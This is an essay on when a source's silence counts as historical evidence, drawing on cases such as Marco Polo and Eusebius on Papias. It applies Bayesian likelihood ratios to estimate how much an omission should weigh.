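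Foot-binding certainly existed in Polo's time, but it is unclear how common it was. *Marco Polo*, a 1996 Los Angeles Times article that includes an interview with Wood, lists it among customs that were commonplace in thirteenth-century China. A course text from Universitat Pompeu Fabra suggests it was probably confined to upper-class Chinese women. Neither the Mongols nor the two peoples who ruled north China before them adopted it. In the cities where Polo mostly stayed, women seldom went out, and those who did were usually completely covered.

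Odoric of Pordenone, a missionary who reached China a few decades later, did mention bound feet, which is a difficulty for the critics. Barrett suggests that the custom may have declined during the wars of the Mongol conquest, when immobility was dangerous, and revived by the time Odoric arrived. This is a guess, but he supports it by noting that women led some of the warlord bands of the period and can hardly have had bound feet.

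Polo's book may mention an effect of foot-binding. Jackson points out that one version, which survives in a fifteenth-century Latin manuscript from Toledo, says that Chinese women take very small steps, but gives a reason other than foot-binding. If the passage goes back to Polo, he noticed or heard about this effect without learning the cause. Jackson adds that about 120 manuscripts of the book survive and many contain passages missing from others, so a lost manuscript may have mentioned tea or foot-binding explicitly.

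Travellers who undoubtedly visited a country also left things out. According to Barrett, Odoric ignored tea, the Great Wall, porcelain and Chinese writing, all of which Wood expected Polo to discuss. Rossabi adds that the Buddhist pilgrim Xuanzang and the Moroccan traveller Ibn Battuta failed to mention important features of India. If visitors often omit such things, an omission is weak evidence that someone never went. However, Odoric is only one traveller, and he did mention the bound feet.

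### Polo's absence from Chinese records

Wood also argued from the silence of other sources. Nobody has found Polo's name in the extensive Chinese records of the period, or in the gazetteers (local histories) of Yangzhou, a city he supposedly governed for three years. Barrett replies that, apart from one missionary, Chinese sources mention no visiting Italians until after the Mongols fell. Yet some were certainly there. Jackson cites Pietro da Lucalongo, a Venetian merchant who travelled out with a missionary in 1291 and bought him the land for a church. The officials who compiled the records may never have heard of most such merchants, so their failure to mention Polo shows little about whether he came.

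The claim that Polo was governor is different, because local historians would surely have known who governed their city. De Smedt's phrase "as related" matters here, because the gazetteers' silence is evidence against Polo's having been governor but hardly against his having been there as a merchant. Jackson regards the governorship claim as one of the two most implausible in the book and notes that it is missing from several important groups of manuscripts. A later copyist may have added it.

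### The evidence that he went

Explaining the omissions does not by itself show that Polo reached China, so Wood's critics also rely on details in Polo's book that would have been hard to learn anywhere else.

Some of these details concern his journey home. According to the book, the Polos left China with three envoys, Oulatai, Apousca and Coja, who were escorting a princess to Persia. *Chinese Research on Marco Polo's Devisement dou monde* (Ma, 2025) describes how the historian Yang Zhijiu found all three names in 1941 in a Chinese record from 1290 about fitting out their fleet. A Persian chronicle describes the embassy's arrival and apparently names only Coja, as its leader. In Polo's account, he is the only one of the three who survived the voyage.

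Ma calls this the only direct confirmation that Polo was in China. That is slightly too strong, since neither the Chinese nor the Persian account mentions the Polos, and Polo could have learned the names by meeting the survivors in Persia. But Polo's knowledge of the names is hard to reconcile with Wood's view that he never went beyond the Black Sea.

The economic evidence is broader. Chang (2014) reviews *Marco Polo Was in China* (2012), in which the historian Hans Ulrich Vogel compares Polo's descriptions of money, salt and taxes with Chinese sources. Vogel lists 23 points about paper money and finds that Polo describes all of them in more detail than any of eight other non-Chinese medieval writers. Polo was also the only non-Chinese writer to report that people in Yunnan used cowrie shells as money, and he correctly said the shells came from India. He could not have copied the dynasty's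 official history, because scholars compiled it only after the dynasty fell.

The historian Herbert Franke observed that Polo seems to know too much about some subjects and may have used a written source, perhaps in Persian, and Barrett finds this telling. Vogel answers that no such guidebook exists. This is itself an argument from silence, and a weak one, since so many medieval manuscripts have been lost. His better argument is that none of the Persian or Arabic writers he examined gives comparable detail about Chinese money and salt.

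This evidence also helps with the knowledge condition, because it indicates what sort of position Polo was in. A foreign merchant or minor official working for the Mongols would learn about money, salt and taxes, but might see little of the women in wealthy Chinese households. This explains his silence about tea less well, since merchants sold it in every market. Ma concludes that Polo most likely reached China. According to Ma, when Wood spoke at a conference on the subject in Tianjin in 2000, she neither denied that Polo had been to China nor raised any new doubts.

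### Questions to ask about any author

The following questions can be put to anyone who claims that an author must have known something:

1. Did the thing exist at that date, in the form the argument supposes? A wall of the sixteenth century is no use against a traveller of the thirteenth.
2. By what route would the author have learned of it? The answer should name people, places or documents, and say whether the news had time to arrive.
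3. Would the author have recognised it? He may have seen only an effect, or mistaken it for something more familiar.
4. What else did the author know that he could have learned only by the same route? If he knew several such things, he probably had access to this one too.
5. Did other people in a similar position know of it?

Often the only reason given for thinking the author would have known is that they were learned, famous or an expert in the subject, which anyone could have said of Augustine too. Someone who gives only this reason has assumed the knowledge condition without showing that it holds.

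## Checking that the author would have written it down

Authors leave out nearly everything they know, so the mention condition probably fails more often than the others. A historian can often show from dates, routes and documents that news reached a writer. But to show that the writer would have written it down, the historian has to work out what that writer considered worth including, usually from the same text that omits the news.

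Isaac Taylor, a nineteenth-century writer (quoted by Garraghan in passages reprinted by Scriptural Mormonism), remarked that ancient historians often omit facts that they must have known and that belonged in their story. We know of these facts from coins, inscriptions, statues or buildings. Langlois and Seignobos similarly observed that anyone who helps to collect reports of earthquakes, rabies or stranded whales learns that such events are far more common than people suppose and that many leave no written trace.

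### The two cases Langlois and Seignobos accepted

Langlois and Seignobos thought silence conclusive in two kinds of case. In the first, the author meant to record every fact of a certain class and must have known them all. Their examples are the *Notitia dignitatum*, the late Roman register of provinces, and the *Germania*, in which the Roman historian Tacitus set out to list the peoples of Germany. They concluded that a people missing from Tacitus's list did not exist at the time.

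This is a good rule, because someone compiling a complete list has no obvious reason to skip an entry. The *Notitia* is the stronger example, since officials compiled it for the government that ran the provinces. Tacitus was writing about peoples who mostly lived beyond the frontier, and he ends his book by admitting that reports of the most distant ones sound like fables and that he cannot determine whether they are true. The knowledge condition is therefore doubtful for those regions, even if he wanted a complete list. He may also have counted as one people several groups that a modern historian would separate.

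In the second case, the fact would have made such a strong impression on the author that he would have had to include it. Langlois and Seignobos gave the example of Gregory of Tours, a sixth-century bishop who wrote a long history of the Frankish kings. They argued that if the Frankish people had held regular assemblies, Gregory could not have described the life of the kings without mentioning those assemblies.

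This case is less safe than they thought. It depends on a claim about what was in Gregory's mind, and an author can decide not to write about a fact that made a deep impression on him. Think Christian Theism's *8 Examples of the Weaknesses of the Argument from Silence* (2022), which draws many of its cases from Timothy McGrew, gives a counterexample. The church historian Eusebius wrote a biography of the emperor Constantine that never mentions the deaths of his wife Fausta and his son Crispus, who were both killed on Constantine's orders. The killings almost certainly made a deep impression on Eusebius, but they would have been very difficult to explain in a book that praised the emperor.

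The argument about Gregory can be improved, though. He recounts many wars, successions and quarrels, and an assembly with real power would have played a part in some of them. He would then have had to mention it in passing, even if he thought it too familiar to describe. This version depends on how many occasions he had to mention an assembly, which anyone can check by reading the book. It is weaker against an assembly that met regularly but decided little. It also depends on what counts as an assembly, since Gregory does describe King Clovis calling his army together to inspect its weapons.

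Jacob Neusner, a historian of Judaism, made a similar argument about the exilarch, the official who headed the Jewish community in Babylonia. One surviving story vividly describes the community's dealings with its Parthian rulers but mentions no exilarch. Neusner admitted that this was an argument from silence but considered the silence "practically probative". It was an exilarch's job to represent the Jews to the government, so one would expect a detailed story about such dealings to mention him.

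### Why authors leave things out

Authors often omit facts that lie outside their work's purpose. Thucydides never mentions Socrates, his contemporary and fellow Athenian, but he was writing a history of a war, and Socrates mattered little to its course. Nobody concludes from this that Socrates did not exist, because Plato, Xenophon and Aristophanes all wrote about him.

The most famous case is Pliny the Younger, who saw Vesuvius erupt in AD 79 from across the Bay of Naples. His two letters to Tacitus about it are the only eyewitness account, and they never name Pompeii or Herculaneum. McGrew (2011), in the epistemology handbook chapter *Evidence*, uses this as an example of how silence can mislead. Think Christian Theism overstates the omission by claiming that the letters don't mention the destruction of the cities at all. In the first letter, Pliny writes that "whole cities and their people"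 shared his uncle's fate (*Pliny the Younger, Letters 6.16 and 6.20*, translated by Betty Radice).

Berry (2008), in *Letters from an advocate*, explains why. Tacitus had asked for an account of how Pliny's uncle died, to use in his *Histories*, and Pliny says at the start and again near the end that this is his subject. Pliny wrote the letters in about 106 or 107, more than 25 years after the eruption, to a man who already knew of it. He does name Stabiae, another town the eruption buried, because his uncle died there.

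Tacitus seems to have had similar priorities. He mentions the buried coast of Campania at the beginning of the *Histories*, alongside burnt temples and adultery in high places. Berry infers that such disasters interested him mainly as a gloomy setting for political events. Modern readers expect Pliny to discuss Pompeii because it has become one of the most important Roman archaeological sites, but Pliny could not have foreseen that.

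Contemporaries may also leave something out because they consider it unimportant. The historian Krishnaji Chitnis observes that writers of the time recorded nothing about the greatness of Magna Carta, the charter King John of England granted in 1215, because they saw it as one of several similar feudal documents. Their silence would be very poor evidence that there was no charter, but it is much better evidence that few people then regarded it as the founding document of English liberty, since anyone who did would have had good reason to say so.

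The archaeologist Anthony Snodgrass coined the term "positivist fallacy" for the assumption that the surviving texts and remains document the significant events of the past. Livius' *Positivist Fallacy* illustrates it with the battle in the Teutoburg Forest, in which Germanic forces destroyed a Roman army. Four ancient writers describe the battle, and generations of scholars considered it decisive for European history. The same assumption leads people to treat an event missing from the sources as either trivial or unreal.

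Writers also leave out things that are too familiar to mention. James Amelang, a historian who studied the autobiographies of early European artisans, found the artisans surprisingly silent about their own trades. They obviously knew their work, but perhaps they saw no need to describe it. Amelang warns that historians may be looking for what matters to them rather than to the artisans. Scholarly works can have similar omissions. *Religion and Arguments from Silence* discusses the Victorian theologian J. B. Lightfoot's view that Eusebius had no reason to note earlier writers' use of books of scripture that nobody disputed.

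Embarrassment explains the gap in the biography of Constantine and shows a flaw in Garraghan's version of the mention condition. Garraghan asked whether silence would have harmed the author, but when a fact is embarrassing, one has to ask whether mentioning it would have harmed him more. Brooks thinks military reports suffer badly from this problem, although armies need accurate information more than most institutions do. Officers record misses as hits and routs as victories, and they leave out criticism of their superiors out of loyalty.

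Writing a thing down can also be dangerous. Brooks cites an ancient Chinese story in which a minister of the state of Qi has his ruler killed. The court scribe records that the minister murdered his lord, and the minister executes him. Two of the scribe's brothers write the same words and are executed too. When another brother writes them again, the minister gives up. If the scribes had given in, the official record would not have shown who was responsible.

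Sometimes the authorities prevent publication. Langlois and Seignobos cited the secret acts of governments and the complaints of the lower classes. They thought this silence had misled many historians into believing in the "good old times". Because no document mentions officials abusing their power or peasants complaining, historians conclude that nobody was suffering. The same problem arose in Morocco, where a truth commission began work in 1999 on torture and secret detention. A government that hides its prisons is unlikely to keep an open record of what happens inside them. The scholars Wu and Livescu point out that the lack of records of torture does not show that the secret prisons were free of it.

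In some cases nobody knows why a writer left something out. In 1103 the Chinese monk Changlu Zongze wrote a code of rules, the "Rules of Purity", for monasteries of the Chan school of Buddhism (known in Japan as Zen). A contemporary's preface to a collection of Zongze's writings does not mention the code. None of his biographers mentions it either, nor do the *Transmission of the Lamp* records, which recount the lives of Chan masters. Pure Land Buddhists, who exalted Zongze, also wrote about him without mentioning it. Yet a copy of the code survives, and in it Zongze identifies himself as the author.

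Yifa, a scholar of the code, uses this case to warn against arguments from silence. Some of the omissions are easy to explain, since a writer praising Zongze's devotion might have had little use for his rules on running a monastery. The preface's omission is harder to explain, because we would normally expect someone introducing an author's writings to mention a major work. If the last copy of the code had perished, a historian could have argued confidently that Zongze never wrote it. That historian might have challenged others to explain why so many admirers would have left it out, and their failure to find a reason would have proved little.

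### Silences that scholars find convincing

The silence of each Talmud about the text of the other is stronger evidence than any of these, since only the mention condition is in doubt. Both works consist largely of rabbis' opinions and disputes about them, and the editors regularly attribute opinions to particular people and places. The Babylonian Talmud often reports what "they say in the West", meaning in Palestine. A written collection of western opinions would have been the sort of material its editors used. They could have borrowed from such a text without acknowledging it, so the argument depends on their habit of naming sources. But this habit is visible throughout the work, so Louis Jacobs had much better grounds than a general impression of what a learned editor would do.

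Another case is Cicero, the Roman orator and statesman, who never mentions any work on oratory by Cato the Elder, a leading politician of the previous century. Such a treatise would have belonged in the *Brutus*, Cicero's history of Roman orators, in which Cato is an important figure. Cicero had also clearly looked for Cato's writings, since he reports in the *Brutus* that he had found and read more than 150 of Cato's speeches. He could more easily have missed a few passing remarks about speaking in a work on something else, so his silence is evidence mostly against a substantial treatise.

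Cicero's silence is more informative in some works than in others. When he defended Marcus Caelius Rufus in court in 56 BC, he did not mention a quaestorship, a junior magistracy, and some scholars have wondered whether Caelius ever held the office. Michael Alexander, who studied the prosecution side of trials in Cicero's time, replies that several factors might have kept Cicero from mentioning it. A defence speech selects whatever will help to win the case, whereas the *Brutus* is a survey, and leaving out a major work by a major figure would have been a fault in it.

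In the strong cases, the author was well informed, the missing item belongs to the subject of the work, the author regularly includes items of that kind, and no one has found a motive for leaving this one out. Brooks's two signs of a telling absence, a sharp boundary in time and a substitute where the missing thing should be, can add to such a case because they count against some of the ordinary explanations. If an idea is missing from every text before a certain date and common afterwards, it is less likely that the earlier authors all found it too familiar to mention.

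### Why a mention seems likelier than it was

In the 2014 article responding to Lange's request for guidelines, McGrew attributes the appeal of arguments from silence to a known cognitive bias. People overestimate how likely we would be to have a mention of a fact if it were true. This is the most important estimate in the argument, and the error makes the argument look much stronger than it is.

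A historian's own interests can push the estimate in the same direction. Someone who has spent years studying a battle finds it hard to imagine a contemporary who knew of it and wrote about the harvest instead. History of Philosophy's tenth rule for reading old texts is that "silence is not louder than words". The reason given is that what we expect a philosopher to discuss depends largely on what we find important, so we may project our own concerns onto the text. The rule makes an exception for authors who say they are holding something back, as the medieval philosopher Maimonides did in the preface to his *Guide*.

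The philosopher Chike Jeffers, commenting on the rule, describes a case where he deliberately breaks it. John Locke invested in the slave trade and helped write a constitution for Carolina that gave slaveowners nearly absolute power. His *Second Treatise* sets out when slavery is justified but does not discuss the Atlantic trade. Some readers think he meant his argument to justify that trade, while others reply that his own restrictions clearly rule it out. Jeffers agrees with the second group and takes the silence as a sign of how little Locke valued African lives. Locke clearly meets the knowledge condition, but scholars still disagree about what the omission means. It may not have been deliberate, since Locke may never have considered the question.

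Hindsight can cause the opposite error. In a passage quoted by Think Christian Theism, McGrew admits that we can guess why Eusebius left out the deaths of Crispus and Fausta. But if nobody had told us about the omission, he says, we might have opened the book curious to see how Eusebius would handle them. "Hindsight alters our expectations," he concludes. Once we know that an author omitted something true, we easily find a motive and start to feel that the omission was natural. A list of famous omissions, like the one in this section, may therefore make silence seem less informative than it is. The list is also a biased sample, because people collect omissions that are surprising and don't list the events that chroniclers reported.

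One remedy for both errors is to estimate how likely the author was to mention an event before checking the text. A historian can ask a colleague who knows the period, but has not read the text, which of twenty events its author would mention. If the author mentions only half of the events the colleague was sure of, both should be less confident that the next silence is evidence.

### Counting comparable facts

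A more direct test is to count how many comparable facts, known from elsewhere, the author does mention. It replaces a guess about his character with his actual record, and it works as follows:

1. Define the class before counting. The facts should resemble the disputed one in kind, importance, date and relevance to the work.
2. List known members of the class from other evidence, such as excavations or independent texts.
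3. Count how many of them the author mentions.
4. Look at the ones he omits. If they share a feature with the disputed fact, such as embarrassing the same patron, the overall rate is too generous.

Suppose we know from excavations and other writers that a town had twelve fires, and a local annalist mentions eleven of them. He would probably have recorded a thirteenth fire too, so his silence about it is fairly good evidence that it did not happen. If he mentions only three of the twelve, he would most likely have said nothing about the thirteenth whether it happened or not.

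The second step is easy to get wrong. If a historian lists only fires known from the annals themselves, the annalist will appear to have recorded every one. The annals of Bergen in Norway report several fires but do not mention a major one in about 1225–30, which is known only because several excavations found traces of it. An archaeologist and a historian who studied the problem together concluded that the fire was real, and could only speculate that the annalists attached no special significance to it.

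A few comparable facts cannot justify high confidence, even if the author mentioned every one. The rule of succession, a standard estimate, starts by treating every possible rate of mention as equally likely. If an author mentioned all *n* comparable facts, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that he would mention the next one. Five out of five gives 6/7, or about 86 percent. It takes 18 out of 18 to reach 95 percent and 98 out of 98 to reach 99 percent. Few ancient authors could be tested on 98 comparable facts, which is a reason to doubt De Smedt's and Garraghan's talk of certainty.

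The test also applies to Paul's letters. Duncan holds that only an expert can judge the probability that Paul "would have mentioned" the events of Jesus's life, and that it cannot be quantified. But his list of what Paul does mention allows a rough estimate. Apart from the crucifixion, the list is short and includes the last meal, a ruling on divorce, and an instruction that preachers should earn their living from the gospel. Paul certainly knew of all three, yet among the seven letters that scholars generally accept as his, they appear only in First Corinthians. If that letter had been lost, a historian could have argued that Paul knew nothing of any of them.

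If each letter had an independent one in seven chance of including a given fact that Paul knew, all seven would omit it with probability (6/7)⁷, or about 34 percent. The true chance of omission is probably higher, because the count leaves out anything Paul knew and never mentioned. Jesus's trial or miracles might have been more useful to Paul than a ruling on divorce, which would make their absence somewhat more surprising. But at these rates, his silence about any one of them is weak evidence that he had not heard of it.

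## Putting the conditions into probabilities

A historian who calls Paul's silence weak evidence still has to work out how far it should change their mind about what he knew. They can do this with Bayes' rule, which combines the prior probability, or how likely the claim was before anyone considered the silence, with the likelihood ratio, which Wallach calculated for empty searches.

### Bayes' rule

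The rule is simplest when stated in odds. If there is a 25 percent chance that an event happened, the odds against it are 75 to 25, or 3 to 1. A historian who learns that a source is silent should multiply these odds by the likelihood ratio. With y for the event and a vertical bar for "given that", the rule is

P(not y | silence) / P(y | silence) = [P(not y) / P(y)] × [P(silence | not y) / P(silence | y)].

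The annalist recorded eleven of the twelve fires known from other evidence. Suppose a late legend describes another fire, and a historian thinks the legend is as likely to be true as false. Of 24 such legends, we would expect 12 to be true and 12 false. The annalist would be silent about all 12 imaginary fires but only one of the real ones. Since 12 of the 13 fires he leaves out are imaginary, his silence raises the probability that the fire did not happen from 50 to 92 percent, a likelihood ratio of 12. An annalist who recorded only three of the twelve known fires would be silent about 12 imaginary fires and nine real ones. His silence would raise the probability only from 50 to 57 percent, a likelihood ratio of 1.3.

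The 92 percent is a little too high, because twelve fires are a small sample. With the rule of succession, the first annalist's chance of recording the next fire is 6/7, which lowers the likelihood ratio to 7 and the probability to 88 percent.

### Whether absence is evidence at all

Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, uses the rule to test the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. One of his examples is a search for bear tracks in the snow around a cabin. He makes three assumptions:

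1. The searcher is not already certain that a bear came.
2. Tracks are more probable if a bear came than if none did.
3. The searcher takes into account everything else they know.

The probabilities of finding tracks and of finding none add up to 1, whether or not a bear came. So if tracks are more probable with a bear, their absence is more probable without one. The likelihood ratio is then above 1, and finding no tracks makes a visit less probable. This holds for any prior probability strictly between 0 and 1.

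The third assumption rules out some mistaken inferences from silence. If a friend at the cabin always covers up bear tracks, clean snow is equally probable with or without a bear, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the snow is no evidence either way. Likewise, a historian who knows that monks erased every reference to a disgraced abbot learns nothing from finding none. Seeing no tracks is also no evidence if nobody looks, since a person who stays indoors will see none whether or not a bear has passed.

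Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used the saying in 2002 about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and the astronomer Carl Sagan used it about intelligent life on other planets. Stephens replies that if the existence of the weapons or the aliens would have made a search more likely to find something, then finding nothing was evidence against them. He allows that both men may have meant only that absence of evidence is not proof of absence, which is true.

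His result gives the direction of the change but not its size, as he acknowledges, and the change can be tiny. Stephens notes that the philosopher Elliott Sober examined the same kind of reasoning in debates about fossils. Suppose biologists want to know whether two species have a common ancestor, and the chance of finding a fossil intermediate between them is 1 in 1,000 if they do and 1 in 100,000 if they don't. Finding the fossil would multiply the odds in favour of a common ancestor by 100. Failing to find it would multiply the odds against by 0.99999/0.999, or about 1.001. The saying is strictly false here, but believing it would put the odds off by only about a tenth of a percent.

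Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, similarly hold that the textbook examples of that argument are weak rather than unsound.

### McGrew's three factors

To find the size of the change, a historian has to estimate how likely we would be to have a mention if the event had happened. McGrew's 2014 article divides this into three questions, which *Religion and Arguments from Silence* sets out:

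1. If the event happened, how probable is it that the author noticed it?
2. If he noticed it, how probable is it that he recorded it?
3. If he recorded it, how probable is it that the record survived and that historians know of it?

These are the knowledge, mention and survival conditions, with a probability in place of each "would have". Since each question assumes that the previous step succeeded, the answers can simply be multiplied:

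P(mention | y) ≥ P(noticed) × P(recorded, if noticed) × P(survived, if recorded).

The product is a minimum because a mention can also reach us by other routes. A chronicler who never learned of a battle might repeat a legend about it that happens to be true, or a later copyist might add the battle to his text. These routes are usually unlikely enough to ignore. When they are, and the event happened, the probability of a mention is roughly the product, m, and the probability of silence is roughly 1 − m.

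The likelihood ratio also depends on the probability of silence if the event did not happen. McGrew treats this as close to 1 in the examples, since authors seldom report a particular event that never occurred. That is reasonable for a change of tax collector, but less so for a royal visit that a monastery would have liked to claim. If silence is certain when the event did not happen, the likelihood ratio is 1/(1 − m), and even odds become a probability of 1/(2 − m) that the event did not happen. A 10 percent chance of a false report would lower the ratio by at most a tenth.

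The table gives the results when all three factors are equal. In the last column, the historian starts 90 percent confident that the event happened.

| Each factor | Chance of a mention if the event happened | Likelihood ratio | Probability it did not happen, starting from 50% | Probability it did not happen, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 1.1 | 53% | 11% |
| 0.67 | 0.30 | 1.4 | 59% | 14% |
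| 0.8 | 0.51 | 2.0 | 67% | 19% |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 3.7 | 79% | 29% |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | 7.0 | 88% | 44% |
| 0.97 | 0.91 | 11.5 | 92% | 56% |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 33.7 | 97% | 79% |

McGrew's examples are the rows for 0.9 and 0.67. A historian may feel the case is good if the author probably knew of the event and probably would have written it down, and the record probably would have survived. But if "probably" means two chances in three each time, we would have a mention of a real event only 30 percent of the time, so the silence is very weak evidence against the event. A likelihood ratio of 10, a common threshold for strong evidence, requires m to be 0.9 and each factor to be nearly 0.97. Few historians could defend such a high figure for even one factor.

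The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If there is only a 0.5 chance that the author would have recorded the event, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 2, even if he certainly knew of the event and his book certainly survives. Estimating the most doubtful factor first therefore saves work, because if it is 0.5, research into the other two cannot turn the silence into strong evidence.

Some arguments need fewer factors. If we have the complete text in which the mention would have appeared, the survival factor is 1, and two remaining factors of 0.9 give a likelihood ratio of 5.3 instead of 3.7. If the conclusion is only that the author did not know something, as with the two Talmuds, the first factor is also unnecessary.

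### When another source reports the event

Suppose a historian is 90 percent confident that a battle took place because a reliable chronicle reports it. A second chronicler, whose book also covers the period, does not mention the battle. If all three factors are 0.9 for the second chronicler, his silence lowers the historian's confidence to 71 percent. If no source had reported the battle, the same silence would have made it quite improbable.

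The odds against the battle were 1 to 9, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed 9, and each factor has to be above 0.96, before the historian should think that the battle probably did not happen. To be 95 percent confident that there was no battle, the historian would need a ratio of 171, with each factor about 0.998. De Smedt was therefore right that silence can outweigh an explicit text, but it does so only when the conditions hold almost without exception. Strong's preference for positive testimony is wrong as a universal rule, though it will give the right answer in most cases where the testimony is good.

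The sceptic has a stronger case when the testimony is poor. If a story first appears centuries after the event, a historian might give it only a 20 percent chance of being true. Three factors of 0.8 give a likelihood ratio of only about 2, but that raises the probability that the story is false from 80 to 89 percent. This may be why Launoy's conclusions about the saints were often better than his rule. The legends he attacked were already improbable, so he needed little further evidence from the silence of early writers.

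People who argue from silence often leave out the prior probability. A blog post, *The Argument from Silence, Part 2*, examines Peter Kirby's argument against the story that Jesus's tomb was found empty. Kirby relies on the silence of Christian writers outside the four gospels, up to the time of Justin Martyr in the second century. The post notes that he never discusses how probable the empty tomb was before considering the silence, and supplies that premise for him. It also finds that he offers only "some reason to think" that one of these writers would have mentioned the tomb. They may have seen no need to, since the gospels already had.

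If a historian is certain that an event happened, the odds against it are zero, and multiplying zero by any likelihood ratio gives zero. Nobody doubts that Constantine had his son Crispus killed, so Eusebius's silence in his biography of the emperor cannot count against it. The silence can only change what we think of Eusebius, which is the reverse argument. Bayes' rule applies there too, but to a claim about the author's motives instead of the event.

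### Eusebius on Papias

The most detailed attempt to put numbers into McGrew's formula also concerns Eusebius. In the early fourth century he wrote a history of the Church that quotes many earlier works now lost. One was by Papias, a second-century bishop of Hierapolis in Asia Minor, who had collected sayings of Jesus in five books. Eusebius reports what Papias wrote about the origins of the gospels of Mark and Matthew, but nothing from Papias about the origins of Luke and John.

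Cassels, in *Supernatural Religion*, a Victorian attack on the evidence for miracles, took Eusebius's silence about whether Papias knew John's gospel as strong presumptive evidence against that gospel. He wrote that Eusebius "never fails to enumerate" the New Testament books that early writers refer to, and so would certainly have mentioned John's gospel if Papias had shown any knowledge of it. Zachary Milstead's 2018 article *Religion and Arguments from Silence* reconstructs the whole argument as a chain. Eusebius does not report that Papias mentioned the gospels of Luke and John, so Papias did not mention them. If he did not mention them, he did not know them as we have them. If a bishop so well placed did not know them, they either did not exist yet or had no authority.

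J. B. Lightfoot replied in 1875 that this was an argument from silence at second hand, since it inferred what Papias did not know from what Eusebius did not say about him. His main answer was that Eusebius had announced he would record which early writers used a book if Christians had disputed whether it belonged in scripture. For undisputed books, he would report only what earlier writers said about them, such as how they came to be written. The four gospels were undisputed, so Eusebius had no reason to note that Papias quoted one of them.

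Lightfoot then checked what Eusebius did with writers whose works survive. Theophilus of Antioch quotes the opening of John's gospel and names John as its author. Eusebius ignores this, but notes that Theophilus used the Book of Revelation, which was disputed. Irenaeus quotes Paul's letters more than two hundred times. Eusebius's account of the scriptures Irenaeus used omits all of these quotations but includes his one quotation from the *Shepherd of Hermas*, a work outside the New Testament. Lightfoot found the same pattern in Eusebius's treatment of Clement of Rome, Ignatius, Polycarp and Justin Martyr.

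This is a good example of counting comparable facts. All six writers used undisputed books by Paul or the evangelists, and Eusebius did not think the quotations worth listing in any of the six cases. The rule of succession therefore gives a one in eight chance that he would have thought Papias's quotations worth listing.

Cassels answered that Eusebius did list quotations from the first letters of Peter and John, which Eusebius also called undisputed. Lightfoot's explanation was that these belonged to a group of letters of mixed standing, all of which Eusebius treated alike. Cassels also suggested that Eusebius might have omitted some quotations by oversight. But this would not help Cassels's original argument, because an author who overlooks quotations is no more likely to report them than one who leaves them out on purpose.

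Lightfoot's better reply was that Eusebius's silence supports a different claim. Lightfoot admitted that Eusebius meant to record anything early writers reported about the gospels, and Eusebius did quote Papias on Mark and Matthew. If Papias had told a story about the origin of John's gospel, Eusebius would probably have quoted that too. Eusebius's silence is therefore fairly good evidence that Papias told no such story, though not conclusive, since Eusebius also omits Irenaeus's statement that John wrote against the heretic Cerinthus. But Papias could easily have known and used the gospel without telling a story about its origin.

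Lightfoot went further and claimed that the silence was evidence in favour of John's gospel. Eusebius would have cited witnesses for it if anyone had doubted it, so his not doing so suggests that he knew of no doubts. This seems right about Eusebius, but his silence is much weaker evidence about what a bishop in Asia Minor had read two centuries earlier.

#### Milstead's numbers

Because the argument passes through two authors, Milstead extends McGrew's three factors to six. The event is now that the gospels of Luke and John had authority in Papias's day. He gives each factor the highest value he thinks the evidence allows, in order to be charitable to Cassels:

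| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Papias noticed the gospels' standing | 0.95 | He was a bishop close to the places and people concerned |
| Papias recorded it | 0.4 | He was collecting oral traditions rather than surveying books |
| Papias's record survived until Eusebius | 1 | Eusebius quotes from his work |
| Eusebius noticed it | 0.95 | He had the use of a great Christian library |
| Eusebius recorded it | 0.4 | He had no reason to list uses of undisputed books |
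| Eusebius's record survived until now | 0.25 | Ten times an estimated survival rate for ancient Greek documents |

The six probabilities multiply to 0.0361, so the likelihood ratio is 1/0.9639, or about 1.04. On these figures the silence is very weak evidence, raising the probability that the gospels had no such authority from 0.5 to 0.509.

The last factor, a survival rate of 0.25, does not belong there, however. Eusebius's history survives, so if he had recorded Papias's use of John in it, we could read it today. A survival rate would matter if the history were lost and we were wondering whether it had mentioned the fact. Applying a general rate to a surviving book breaks Stephens's requirement to take account of everything we know. With 1 in place of 0.25, the product is 0.1444 and the probability rises to 0.539. Milstead treats silence as very nearly, rather than completely, certain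 if the gospels had no authority. Taking that probability as 0.98 would lower both results by about half a percentage point.

The correction quadruples the chance of a mention but still gives Cassels's argument very little support. The choice of values within Milstead's ranges also makes little difference. With his lowest values for the first five factors and 1 for the last, the probability is 0.501. With his highest values, but with the 0.4 for Eusebius's recording replaced by the one in eight from Lightfoot's check, it is 0.512. This is close to Milstead's original figure, but for a reason that concerns Eusebius himself.

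The argument fails because both authors had only a 0.4 chance of recording what they noticed. If that chance had been 0.9, the product would be 0.73 and the probability 0.79. Cassels and his critics agreed that both authors would have known the gospels' standing. They disagreed only about what each would have chosen to write down, which Lightfoot could investigate by reading Eusebius.

A longer chain of inference also weakens the argument. On the corrected figures, Eusebius's silence has a likelihood ratio of 1.6 for the conclusion that Papias did not mention the gospels. The ratio falls to 1.2 for the conclusion that Papias did not know them, because he could have known them without writing about them. This second argument depends on the silence of two authors, and if all six of its factors were equal, each would have to be above 0.98 for the ratio to reach 10.

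### Whether anyone can know the numbers

In 1966, Lange anticipated the objection that there may be no way to discover how probable it was that a particular historian would hear of an event, or even whether the probability was above one half. An insurer can count how many houses burn down in a year, but a historical event may be the only one of its kind. Lange concluded that historians must go on relying on "their subjective estimations of likelihood".

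Duncan raises the same objection to Stephens, since Bayes' theorem cannot produce numbers unless someone puts numbers in. He emphasizes authority, and considers the argument from Paul's silence incomplete until the person making it adds "in my professional opinion".

They are right that no one can measure these probabilities precisely, and a result like 0.509 implies far more precision than anyone has. But a historian often doesn't need precise numbers. If the chance of a mention is between 0.1 and 0.4, the likelihood ratio is between 1.1 and 1.7, and the silence is weak evidence anywhere in that range. If the chance could be anything from 0.1 to 0.95, the ratio could be anything from 1.1 to 20, so the historian doesn't know how strong the evidence is and should not present it as strong. In Lange's worst case, we can't even tell whether a mention was more likely than not, which is a reason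 to put little weight on the argument.

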